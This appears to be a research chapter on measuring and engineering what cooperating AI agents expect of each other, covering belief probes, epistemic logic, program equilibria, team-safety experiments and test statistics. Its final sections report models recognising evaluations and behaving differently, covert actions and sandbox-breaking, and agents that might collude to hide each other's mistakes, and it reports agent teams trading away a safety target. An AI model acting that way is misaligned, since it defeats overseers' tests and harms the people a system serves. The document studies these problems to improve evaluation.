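A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave an early demonstration of probing for beliefs. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers paired each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and labeled both whether the statement was true and whether the character would believe it.

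They fed each story and statement to Mistral 7B, a small open model. At the last token, they recorded the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. If x is the list of numbers from one head, the probe's estimate that the label is "true" is

ŷ = σ(w · x + b),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the estimates fit the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on stories that it hasn't seen.

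Probes on many attention heads could detect whether the statement was true. Most probes for whether Noor believed it did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations in the direction that a probe associated with "Noor believes this, but it is false". This raised the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Shifting the activations in a random direction had almost no effect.

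These models are old and small. Van Duijn and colleagues report a follow-up study from the same year that found larger models represent beliefs more reliably. But the representations of other people's beliefs still shifted when the researchers changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter.

A successful probe shows only that the information is available in the activations. The model might not use it. For example, A's activations might encode the time of its last backup even if A never considers it. The probe may also predict a belief that the model never formed. Suppose A's activations record that its message arrived, and in the probe's training cases B always expects A to commit when a message has arrived. The probe can then learn to predict "B expects A to commit" from the arrival alone, even if A never drew that conclusion.

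### Tracing a belief through the model

Researchers get closer to showing that a model uses the information in its activations when they can change specific activations and predict the exact answer that will result. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this mainly with Llama 3 70B and very short stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked the same about Bob.

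Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model tracks characters, objects and drinks by order of mention. It marks Bob, the bottle and beer as first, and Carla, the cup and coffee as second. At the word "coffee" it stores a record that combines second character, second object and second drink. When a question names Carla and the cup, the model looks back for the matching record and retrieves "second drink". It then looks back again to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each retrieval a lookback.

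They tested this with interchange interventions. They ran the model on the original story and on an altered one, copied the activations at a chosen word and layer from the altered run into the original run, and recorded how the answer changed. They worked backwards from the answer.

1. They altered the story so that Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. When they copied the activations at the final token from layers beyond 56, the model's answer to the original story changed from "coffee" to "tea". By that depth, the final token already carried the answer word.
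2. They copied the same token from layers 34 to 52 instead, and the answer became "beer". This is not the right answer to either story. In the altered story Carla's drink came first, so the copied activations must have meant "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.
3. They altered the story again, this time only swapping the order of its two sentences. When they exchanged the activations at the two drink words in layers 33 to 38, the model gave the other drink. This places the combined records at the drink words.
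4. They changed the activations at the words for the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34, while holding the drink words fixed. The model again gave the other drink, which suggests that the order marks start out at those words.

Each experiment used 80 stories. The "beer" result is the most convincing, because a model that only copied the answer forward would have output "coffee" or "tea".

The researchers also added sentences about who could see whom. If Bob can see Carla's actions, he should know about the coffee. Copying the activations of such a sentence into a story where Bob couldn't see her changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only at layers 10 to 23. Copying the activations of the question worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, the researchers had to copy both. They conclude that the model links the question to the visibility sentence in those middle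 layers, using a third lookback.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, but it concerns first-order beliefs about two characters. The researchers also used only stories the model answered correctly. A belief about what B believes A will do might involve more lookbacks of the same kind or a quite different process.

### When the input gives the answer away

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a problem that affects both reports and probes. Some researchers have concluded that models can observe their own internal states, because the models correctly predicted labels that the researchers had computed from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues show that the text of the prompt may be enough to predict those labels.

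In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a false claim that conflicted with something they knew, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They used the activations to measure how strongly the model represented each belief, sorted the measurements into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true belief and 54% for the false one, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the initial word representations of "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them, and it scored 50% and 55%. With Gemma 3 27B, the classifier beat the model by 8 or 9 percentage points.

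In another test, they shuffled the labels before training a probe, so that it picked out an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the text. A model that could observe its activations should still have been able to learn this direction from examples. Instead, the tested model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common answer.

So A may answer "What do you expect of B?" by working it out from the log, as any reader could, without consulting whatever led it to act. Even a good answer may be no evidence of what A expected before the question.

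The same problem can undermine a probe for "B expects A to commit". If every log in which B has this expectation contains a delivery receipt, a classifier that looks for the word "receipt" will do just as well. To check for this, the developer should train an equally simple classifier on the raw input. If the probe does no better than that classifier, its success is not evidence of what A has inferred.

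### From decoded beliefs to actions

Sobotka and colleagues ran this check on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, using three kinds of game: repeated two-option games against an opponent with fixed habits, three-player Kuhn poker (a very simple form of poker), and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues to a secret word and try to spot the one player who doesn't know it. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action, and also asked the model the same questions directly.

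The probes were more accurate than the model's own answers about the opponent's habits, the game's equilibrium, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The model's answers were more accurate only for the secret word, where the researchers couldn't use an ordinary probe and instead compared the activations with the representations of the candidate words. A classifier trained on the raw game information was nearly as accurate as the probe for the opponent's habits, which are little more than a count of past moves. It was near chance for the equilibrium, so there the probe was detecting something the model had computed.

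The probes became less accurate as the problem needed more steps. The researchers told the models that the opponent was one of two types and had them identify which. When the types differed only in how often they chose each option, the probes for the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When each type had separate habits for "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. When the types had different payoffs, so that the model first had to work out how each would play, accuracy fell further or levelled off, sometimes close to the 50% expected by chance. The number of steps is only part of the explanation, because the three tasks also differ in other ways. But A also needs several steps to work out what B expects. It has to judge whether its message arrived, what B would conclude from it and what B will do, so a probe may detect nested expectations only weakly.

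The larger models nevertheless chose the best reply most often in the hardest of these tasks, where their activations revealed least about the opponent's type. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without identifying the type.

The models' beliefs also became less responsive over time. Early in a repeated game, the decoded beliefs changed by about as much as Bayes's rule requires. By the tenth round, the changes were too small and matched the correct changes less than half as well. A test with a short log could therefore miss a problem that appears when A and B have worked together for weeks.

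To see whether the decoded beliefs influenced actions, Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction, as Zhu and colleagues had done, and checked whether the model's play moved closer to what it would do if the planted belief were true. In the repeated games it did so in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Results were close to chance for gpt-oss 20B in poker and in The Chameleon, where the push relied on the same weak method as the decoding of the secret word. Even in the repeated games, a simple program that chose the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. Writing the belief into the prompt had a larger effect on the model's choices but didn't reliably improve its payoffs.

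The gap is smaller in newer models. In GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers could test only through its stated beliefs, the gap nearly disappeared in games with two options but reappeared when they added a third.

Okcu and colleagues express this kind of mismatch as a single number, the belief-action gap:

R = max over a′ of E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)].

Here a is the action the agent took, a′ stands for each action it could have taken, and V is the value the agent puts on the result. E is the average over the situations the agent may be in, weighted by its decoded belief. In the migration, if A's decoded belief gives a probability of 0.9 that B will commit, committing is worth 3.6 and holding back is worth 3, so the gap is 0.6 if A holds back. If the probability is 0.6, holding back is the best choice and its gap is zero.

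In the grid world, the researchers had to estimate V from the model's own moves. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it could reason first. On positions not seen in training, the probe of the model's activations identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, so the improvement didn't come from a more accurate representation of the grid.

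These figures depend heavily on the estimates used to calculate them. Okcu and colleagues fitted V separately for the two conditions, and it predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. Guessing among the four moves would predict 25%. The results are therefore better evidence that the gap fell than of how much it fell.

An agent's action can also fail to match its belief because the agent makes a mistake in carrying out the action. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a trial in which agents that take images as input look for hidden treasure. One agent's movement didn't match its stated belief because it confused directions relative to its own position. A developer who finds a mismatch between A's belief and its action should first check that A knows which command starts the migration.

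### What a second-order probe would need

To show that A holds and uses an expectation about what B expects, researchers would need cases where what A believes, what B believes, and what A believes B believes all differ. A yes-or-no question allows only two answers, so the cases need a question with at least three, such as the time of the migration.

Suppose the plan on file gives the time as 8 pm, and agents A and B have both read it. The coordinator then sends both a change to 10 pm. B's copy goes missing, but A gets a faulty receipt showing that it arrived. Later, the coordinator tells A alone that the time is now 1 am. A believes the time is 1 am, B believes it is 8 pm, and A believes that B believes it is 10 pm. If a probe for A's second-order belief is actually reading A's own belief about the time, it will output 1 am instead of 10 pm. A different event settles each layer of A's beliefs,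 so the question of what A believes B believes also has an effective order of 2 by You and colleagues' count.

The researchers should vary the times and the number and order of the messages from case to case. Otherwise the probe might learn that the answer is always the second time listed in the log, which is the kind of information Prakash and colleagues found that models keep. The researchers should also record the activations when A chooses, before anyone asks it about B.

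The probe must then clearly outperform a classifier trained on the raw log. It must also fail a control task, a test John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers assign arbitrary labels to the same inputs, such as one fixed random time for each partner's name, and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones, it is powerful enough to memorise, and its success with the real labels means much less.

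Finally, an intervention on the belief should change what A and B do together. Suppose the agents can't contact each other again and only need to migrate together. A knows that B always makes a backup first and starts half an hour after the time it has in mind. A thinks that time is 10 pm, so A should start at 10:30 pm. But B has 8 pm in mind and will start at 8:30 pm, so the migration will fail. The researchers then copy into A the activations that they think carry its belief about B's belief, taken from a run in which A had reason to think B still had the 8 pm plan.

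If they have found the right activations, A will start at 8:30 pm and the migration will succeed. If they have only made the number 8 more prominent, A may start at 8 pm. If asked, A should still say that the official time is 1 am, since the edit should not change A's own belief. An equally large random edit should have no such effect. This control matters because in Okcu and colleagues' grid world, a targeted push produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push.

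No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions. Zhu et al. and Prakash et al. changed a model's answers about characters' first-order beliefs, and Sobotka et al. changed a player's own moves by editing beliefs about hidden facts and habits. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies the closely related question of how models of the same general type represent interacting agents.

Many developers couldn't run the experiment on their own agents because companies that sell access to closed models don't usually expose the activations. Those developers have to rely on A's reports and choices instead.

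## Making expectations public instead of inferring them

Even if the developer could read A's expectations reliably, she would have to do it again for every new partner and situation. She can avoid some of this work by leaving the agents less to infer. If both agents can see the plan and the rule for acting on it, and can see that the other has seen them, A doesn't have to reconstruct B's expectations from a message log.

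### How one announcement settles every order

Suppose A tests the new format and files a report only if it passes. B may or may not have opened the report. Let p be the claim that the format is sound. There are three possible states:

| State | Is the format sound? | Has B read the report? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |

A knows the test result but not whether B has opened the report, so it can't tell state 1 from state 2. B recognises state 1, but if it hasn't read a report it can't tell state 2 from state 3.

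Say the true state is 1. A considers states 1 and 2 possible and p holds in both, so A knows p. B knows p too, because it considers only state 1 possible. But in state 2, B would also consider state 3 possible, where p is false. A can't rule out state 2, so A doesn't know that B knows p.

Now a coordinator announces to both agents together that the format is sound. This removes state 3, the only state where p is false, so B would now know p in state 2 as well. No chain of the form "A considers it possible that B considers it possible that..." can lead to a state where p is false, so A knows p, knows that B knows it, knows that B knows that A knows it, and so on.

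A program can confirm this without going through the orders one at a time. It starts with the set of states where p holds, removes every state in which some agent considers a state outside the set possible, and repeats until nothing changes. Before the announcement, it starts with states 1 and 2. It removes state 2, because B considers state 3 possible there, and then state 1, because A considers state 2 possible there. Nothing is left, so p is not common knowledge in any state. After the announcement, it again starts with states 1 and 2 but finds nothing to remove, so p is common knowledge in both.

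If one round leaves the set unchanged, every later round will too, so the check covers the whole infinite list. Logicians call this unchanged set a fixed point. Common knowledge of p holds in the largest set X that satisfies X = E(p ∧ X), where E means "everyone knows". Each round that changes the set removes at least one state, so in a model with n states the set can change at most n times.

A more specific announcement can save several rounds of reasoning. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) uses the same method of elimination to solve the puzzles it gives language models as tests. If k children are muddy, all can see each other, and their father announces that at least q are muddy, the muddy children can work out their own state in round k − q + 1. With three muddy children, "at least one" takes three rounds and "at least two" takes only two. If some children can't see all the others, no simple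 formula gives the answer and the program has to eliminate states round by round.

Making an announcement can also make it false. In state 2, the sentence "the format is sound but B doesn't know it" is true until the coordinator says it to B. If a status board lists what each agent has yet to learn, its entries can go out of date as soon as the agents read them.

The announcement must be public. Halpern and Moses point out that the father's statement would not have helped if he had told each child privately. If the coordinator sends A and B separate copies of the news, A again doesn't know whether B has opened its copy. Even a public announcement produces common knowledge only if it is already common knowledge that everyone takes in what the father says. This difficulty disappears in another system Halpern and Moses describe, where several processors share one memory and their knowledge is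 based on its contents. Whatever one of these processors knows is common knowledge among them.

The developer can approximate shared memory with a record that both agents read. Suppose the record closes at 11:30 pm and the agents read it between 11:45 and midnight. If their clocks are never off by 15 minutes or more, both will see the final version. Neither expects a reply, so a missing confirmation can't raise the doubts that stop the agents in the electronic mail game. But if A loses its connection to the record and holds back, B may migrate alone. Unreliable channels therefore still limit coordination, although two readings may be easier to make reliable than a long exchange of messages.

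### Checking the protocol

Real protocols have far more than three states, so developers check them with software. MCMAS, an epistemic model checker from Imperial College London, takes a description of each agent's possible states, its available actions and how its state changes. It then works out which states the system can reach and checks claims about knowledge in them. A developer could use it to check that whenever both agents commit, it is common knowledge that the format is sound. If it isn't, the tool can often produce an example of how the protocol fails.

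This works because the model is finite. If agents remember everything they have seen, the number of situations to check can grow without limit. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) cites a proof that, in that case, no algorithm can check every claim that combines common knowledge with "until", such as "B keeps its old half running until it is common knowledge that A is ready".

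A model checker verifies the protocol on the assumption that the agents read the record and follow it. If B's harness sometimes cuts long notices, the developer has to add a state in which the coordinator has posted the notice but B hasn't seen it. In that state B still thinks the format may be unsound, so the checker will report that p is not common knowledge. If she leaves the state out, the protocol will pass, but the real agents may still fail. The checker also doesn't test whether a language model will do what the record requires. The CooperBench agent that ignored what it had been told about its partner's code would have broken a protocol that passed every check.

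Still, a verified protocol leaves the developer with much simpler questions. She has to check whether A opens the record and follows the rule, and she can test this without B. She can also take part of the job away from the language model. For example, the migration command could read the record itself and run only if both agents have signed up.

### Publishing the rule as well as the facts

Agents can share all the relevant facts and still not know what they have agreed on. Suppose A proposes midnight and B proposes 1 am over a reliable link. Each now knows both times, but not which one the other will use.

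Sierra Miranda and Studer study a simple version in which two agents start with the numbers 0 and 1 and must settle on one of them. The first agent picks the smaller number and doesn't announce its choice. They prove that the result is common knowledge exactly when the first agent's strategy is common knowledge. If the second agent doesn't know the strategy, it doesn't know the result. If the second agent knows the strategy but the first doesn't know that it does, then the first doesn't know that the second knows the result. The same pattern holds at every higher level of knowledge.

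The theorem follows partly from its definition of agreement, which requires the result to be common knowledge. A and B could migrate at the same time just by both following the rule "take the earlier proposal". The first agent could also have announced its choice. But the theorem shows that posting both proposals on the record isn't enough. The developer should also post either the rule for choosing between them or the time itself.

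Agents who know a rule can also infer information that nobody states. Sierra Miranda and Studer's example is a move in Hanabi called a finesse. Dana sees that Eli, who plays next, holds a 1 that he could play, and that Fay, who plays after him, holds the 2. Dana could tell Eli about his 1, which would get one card played. Instead she tells Fay about the 2. Dana's rule is to tell Eli when he has no 1 and to give Fay the hint when he has one. If Eli knows this rule, he can work out that he holds a 1, so one hint gets two cards played. The move is only safe if Dana knows that Eli knows her rule, which is a second-order expectation. If Eli knows the rule but Dana isn't sure that he does, he will play correctly, but she can't count on it.

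Agents trained with copies of themselves tend to develop conventions of this kind, and a new partner won't know them. Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2021 with a training method called off-belief learning. The agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed, known player had made them, such as one that moves at random. It assumes that from now on everyone will play the strategy it is learning. A random player would be just as likely to give Fay the hint whether or not Eli had a 1, so Eli would conclude nothing about his own cards. The agents lose the finesse, but agents from separate training runs play almost as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Repeating the training with the learned strategy in place of the random player brings conventions back one level at a time.

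Hu and colleagues designed the method for agents that learn by playing one game many times. Language-model agents can read a convention, so the developer can write one on the record, such as "if B has not signed by 11:30, B is holding back". Both agents can then look up what B's silence means.

### Programs that read each other

A public rule can be enough for the original migration, but not for the variant in which an agent scores 5 by staying behind while its partner migrates. In that variant, A would gain by breaking a rule it had publicly accepted. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a stronger kind of openness, in which each agent is a program that reads the other's source code before it acts.

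In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe the simplest way for such programs to cooperate. Each commits only if the other's code is identical to its own. If both developers submit this program, each scores 4. A developer who submits anything else can't score more than 3, because the other's program holds back. Neither developer gains by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. But the check is fragile, because an extra space in one copy would make both programs hold back.

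Critch and colleagues study programs that search for proofs instead of checking for identical text. One of them, DUPOC, commits if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its partner will commit, and otherwise holds back. When two copies meet, each seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof that it will find a proof, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would fail. But if k is large enough, both copies find a proof and commit.

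The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose one can prove that a claim would be true if it had a short proof. Then, under some technical conditions, the claim has a proof. Here the claim is "both copies of DUPOC commit". If it had a short proof, both programs would find the proof and commit, making the claim true. Anyone can check this by reading the code, so by the theorem the claim has a proof. The programs find it and commit without working through any levels of expectation.

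The same reasoning applies to CUPOD, a program that looks friendlier because it commits unless it finds a proof that its partner will hold back. Here the claim "both copies hold back" would be true if it had a short proof, so two copies of CUPOD prove it and hold back. When agents can read each other this closely, what they do when they find no proof matters a great deal.

Critch and colleagues couldn't settle what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved that DUPOC holds back and CUPOD commits in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Swapping the two actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof, and the same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs must make opposite choices. DUPOC can't be the one that commits alone, because it commits only when it has proved that its partner will.

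These results don't transfer well to neural networks. A can't prove much about B's behaviour from the billions of numbers that make up B's model, and DUPOC doesn't cooperate with any partner it can't analyse. Even ordinary code has been hard to analyse. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament could read each other's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

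Critch and colleagues think the results might extend beyond formal proofs, to any agent that can derive beliefs from other beliefs, reason about such derivations and estimate how much effort they take. A language model may be able to do this to some extent. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when they had scrambled all the names in the code. These predictions are impressive for a 2025 model, but they aren't proofs, and the strategies were much simpler than a language model.

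A more basic problem arises if an agent can change what it will do without changing what its partner sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both agents can always do this, the outcomes they can sustain with fixed programs are the same as if neither could read the other. For example, if A shows B its system prompt but A's harness can add another instruction afterwards, B has no more reason to commit than before. Letting B question A in advance has the same weakness, because A can answer every test question well and then act differently in the actual interaction.

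A more promising arrangement is to let short programs make the decision. A and B could each write one, read the other's and revise their own, and the harness would then run only those programs. Each agent would therefore be reading the code that actually controls the migration. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner study such games, in which language models submit code that plays for them. They also cite an experiment in which agents trained by reinforcement learning could see each other's strategies and still didn't settle on cooperation, so openness alone may not be enough.

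Openness can also do harm when the developer doesn't want the agents to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues worry that agents meant to check each other's work may collude instead. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, greater openness led to more cooperation, and the same effect could help two agents hide each other's mistakes.

### Acknowledgement between language-model agents

People rarely establish common knowledge by proof. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) follows the psychologist Herbert Clark, who held that one person presents something and the other accepts it, until they have established it well enough for their current purposes. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, propose a way to look for something similar in conversations between language models. They would count a group as having approximate common knowledge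 of a claim when three signs appear within a short period:

- **Aligned beliefs.** All the agents agree about the claim and about what the others believe about it.
- **Reciprocal acknowledgement.** The agents write messages such as "I know that you know the key is red", and the others confirm them.
- **Stability.** No agent changes its beliefs about the claim for at least three turns in a row.

Song and colleagues plan an experiment in which agents explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and must unlock a door at the same moment. All messages go into a transcript that every agent can see. Some groups would talk freely, some would be told to state their own beliefs, and a third set would also be told to say what the other agents believe and to acknowledge it. The researchers expect the last instructions to work best, with beliefs agreeing at least 90% of the time, but have published only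 the proposal.

The signs would be easy to check in a log, but a group could show all of them without having common knowledge. The agents might all agree on the wrong colour, confirm this to each other and never change their minds. The instructions also call for the phrases that count as acknowledgement, so the agents may produce them without using them to decide anything. The check also stops at second-order beliefs, though this may matter less because the transcript is public. To test whether the signs are informative, researchers could compare how often groups with and without them open the door. They could also hide some messages from one agent and see whether the others stop saying "we all know". Song and colleagues plan to study unreliable communication later.

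### Expectations or responsibility

Public measures do help some teams of language-model agents, though perhaps not by changing what the agents expect of each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same Claude model, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the researchers chose the data so that no software could do both. Its safety score was the share of sepsis cases it caught.

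Teams often sacrificed safety where a single agent would not have. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than single agents, while with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point. In a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

The researchers then tried several changes to the teams. A group chat let the agents coordinate. A safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could edit any file. In a safety document, written before dividing up the work, the manager told all the coders what the system had to achieve. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an unchanged team, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of the sepsis gain that the researchers could attribute to agents testing the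 complete system, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

| | Sepsis | News | Share of sepsis gain explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |

Only the combination of document and lead helped reliably. Group chat raised the sepsis score by 54 points for Mythos Preview but lowered it by 3 for Opus 4.6. Having coders review each other's work didn't reliably help, nor did telling each one that it was personally responsible for safety.

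Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system or to try to fix problems they found. Srinivasan and colleagues measured what the agents did but not what they expected of each other, so it's unclear whether this was a failure of expectations. Each coder may have thought that another would check, or the coders may simply have kept to the tasks the manager gave them.

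A safety lead that tests and repairs the software can raise the score without changing the other coders' expectations, even if they have never heard of it. The document seems to have worked differently, because teams that had it were no more likely to test the system. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious about its own part, which could happen even if each coder thought it had the only copy. The percentages in the last column are weaker evidence than the gains, because the researchers assigned the team designs at random but only observed the agents' behaviour. Testing and fixing explained much less of the gains in the news task, and all the models came from one developer.

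In the migration, if A expects B to migrate, A has a reason to migrate too. In the hospital task, however, one coder is enough to test the whole system, so a coder that expects somebody else to do it has a reason not to. Announcing to all eight coders that they are all responsible might therefore do little good, or even make things worse. Naming one of them as lead avoids this problem, since the others can leave the job to the lead and the lead has nobody to leave it to.

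Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing who knows about the lead. In some teams, only the lead would know it had been appointed. In others, every coder would know. In a third set, the manager would announce a lead but never appoint one. If the first two sets did equally well, the gain would probably come from the lead's own work. If the third set did worse than teams with no announcement, the coders must have been relying on somebody else to check. Researchers could test the document's effect by giving all the coders the same text but telling only some teams that everyone had received it. Thomas and colleagues tested people in much the same way when they compared a messenger with a loudspeaker.

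The developer could also make A responsible for both halves of the migration. A would then need no expectation about B's choice, because B would have no choice to make. Mediratta and colleagues' results with conflicting coding requests suggest that this can help a lot. But A would need access to both databases, and the migration command would have to be able to undo a half-finished job if the connection failed.

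## From a finite set of tests to a claim about deployment

Unless one agent does the whole migration, the developer has to decide whether her tests justify letting A and B work on the real databases. She has tested some nested expectations, partners and prompts, but the real nights will differ from all of her tests in ways she can only partly foresee.

### Counting what there is to test

The number of nested expectations grows quickly with the number of agents. A third-order expectation about one fact is a chain such as "A expects that B expects that C expects the new format to be sound". The first agent in a chain can be any of N, and each later one can be any agent except the one just before it, since an agent's expectations about its own expectations don't count. This gives N(N − 1)^(k−1) chains of order k. Two agents have 2 chains at every order, but five agents have 5, 20, 80 and 320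 chains at orders 1 to 4, a total of 425 questions about a single fact.

The developer can skip most of these. Many chains don't affect any agent's choice, and one announcement that all the agents can see settles the whole list. Testing different partners is harder to avoid. Four models make 10 pairings, six of different models and four of a model with its own copy. If it matters which model runs the accounts and which runs the orders, there are 16 arrangements. Trying three versions of the prompts and three lengths of shared history turns the 10 pairings into 90 conditions, before any trials are repeated.

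### What a clean record shows

Suppose A and B go through 300 trials without a failure. If their true failure rate is f and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f were 1% or more, the chance of 300 clean trials would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% upper limit after n clean trials is roughly 3/n, because (1 − f)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when f is close to ln(20)/n, and ln(20) is about 3. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

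This limit applies only to the mixture of conditions she sampled. If she split the 300 trials evenly among ten pairings, each pairing had 30 trials, enough to show only that its failure rate is below about 10%. A pairing that fails one night in twenty would get through 30 trials without a failure about a fifth of the time. To show that every pairing's failure rate is below 1%, she needs 300 clean trials for each, or 3,000 in all. Each of those ten limits would still have a 5% risk of error, so for all ten to hold together with 95% confidence, she needs about 530 clean trials per pairing.

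The trials may also be less independent than they look. If she runs A 30 times on each of ten message logs, she has 300 trials but only ten logs. If A mishandles one log in five, there is about an 11% chance that her ten include none of the logs it mishandles, and repeating the same ten would then never reveal the problem.

She should also count missed migrations as failures. An agent that always holds back never migrates alone, so 300 nights without a lone migration might show only that A never commits.

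### How deployment departs from the tests

New partners are the obvious risk. The two Decrypto programs that never misunderstood a copy of themselves usually lost when paired with each other. If a developer updates the model behind B and leaves A unchanged, A also has a new partner, even though nobody chose one.

Suppose the agents run a migration like this one every night, B has committed on 90 of the last 100 nights, and A uses that record to decide whether to commit. Then B is updated to a model that commits only half the time. After ten more nights the record is about 95 out of 110, or 86%, so A keeps committing. The record doesn't fall below 75% until more than 60 nights after the update, and by then A has migrated alone about 30 times. If A's harness started a fresh record whenever B's version changed, A would at least know that it had little evidence about the new partner.

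An update can also change how much an agent thinks about other agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on very hard security exercises. In a sample of Sol's runs, 43% included speculation about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. For Astra, the figure was under 4%. These agents should not have been looking for each other, so the drop was welcome, and the figures don't show how either model treats an assigned partner. But a test of A with a partner running on Sol would be poor evidence of how A behaves with a partner running on Astra.

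Small changes to a prompt can matter as much, as Kim's experiments with descriptions of the opponents showed. If somebody adds a line to B's prompt that discourages risky changes, the developer's results for B no longer apply, and A may not know about the line. The length of an interaction matters too, since the models that Sobotka and colleagues tested responded less to evidence as a game went on.

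### Agents that recognise a test

The developer could in principle copy all of these differences into her tests, but she can't make a test night real, and language models can often tell. Transformer's news report *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (September 2025) says that Anthropic's model called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time. More recent models do this more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

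Models can detect tests better than their written reasoning shows. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked several questions about where each transcript came from. They scored the answers by the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did best in its family. Since the researchers asked directly, they treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The rate at which models mention a test in their reasoning gives a lower limit.

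It is less clear what models do with this ability. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 37 open models and found that wording could change how often a model complied with a harmful request. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one mid-sized model. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance by about 6 points on average, and telling them that a grader would assess the answer lowered it by about 5. Models that were better at detecting tests tended to resist such framings less (a correlation of −0.79). But of the 15 correlations between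 the study's measures, only this one was statistically significant, so a single score for test awareness would not show how safely a model behaves in real use.

Other results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models. Developers therefore have no standard correction to apply to their results.

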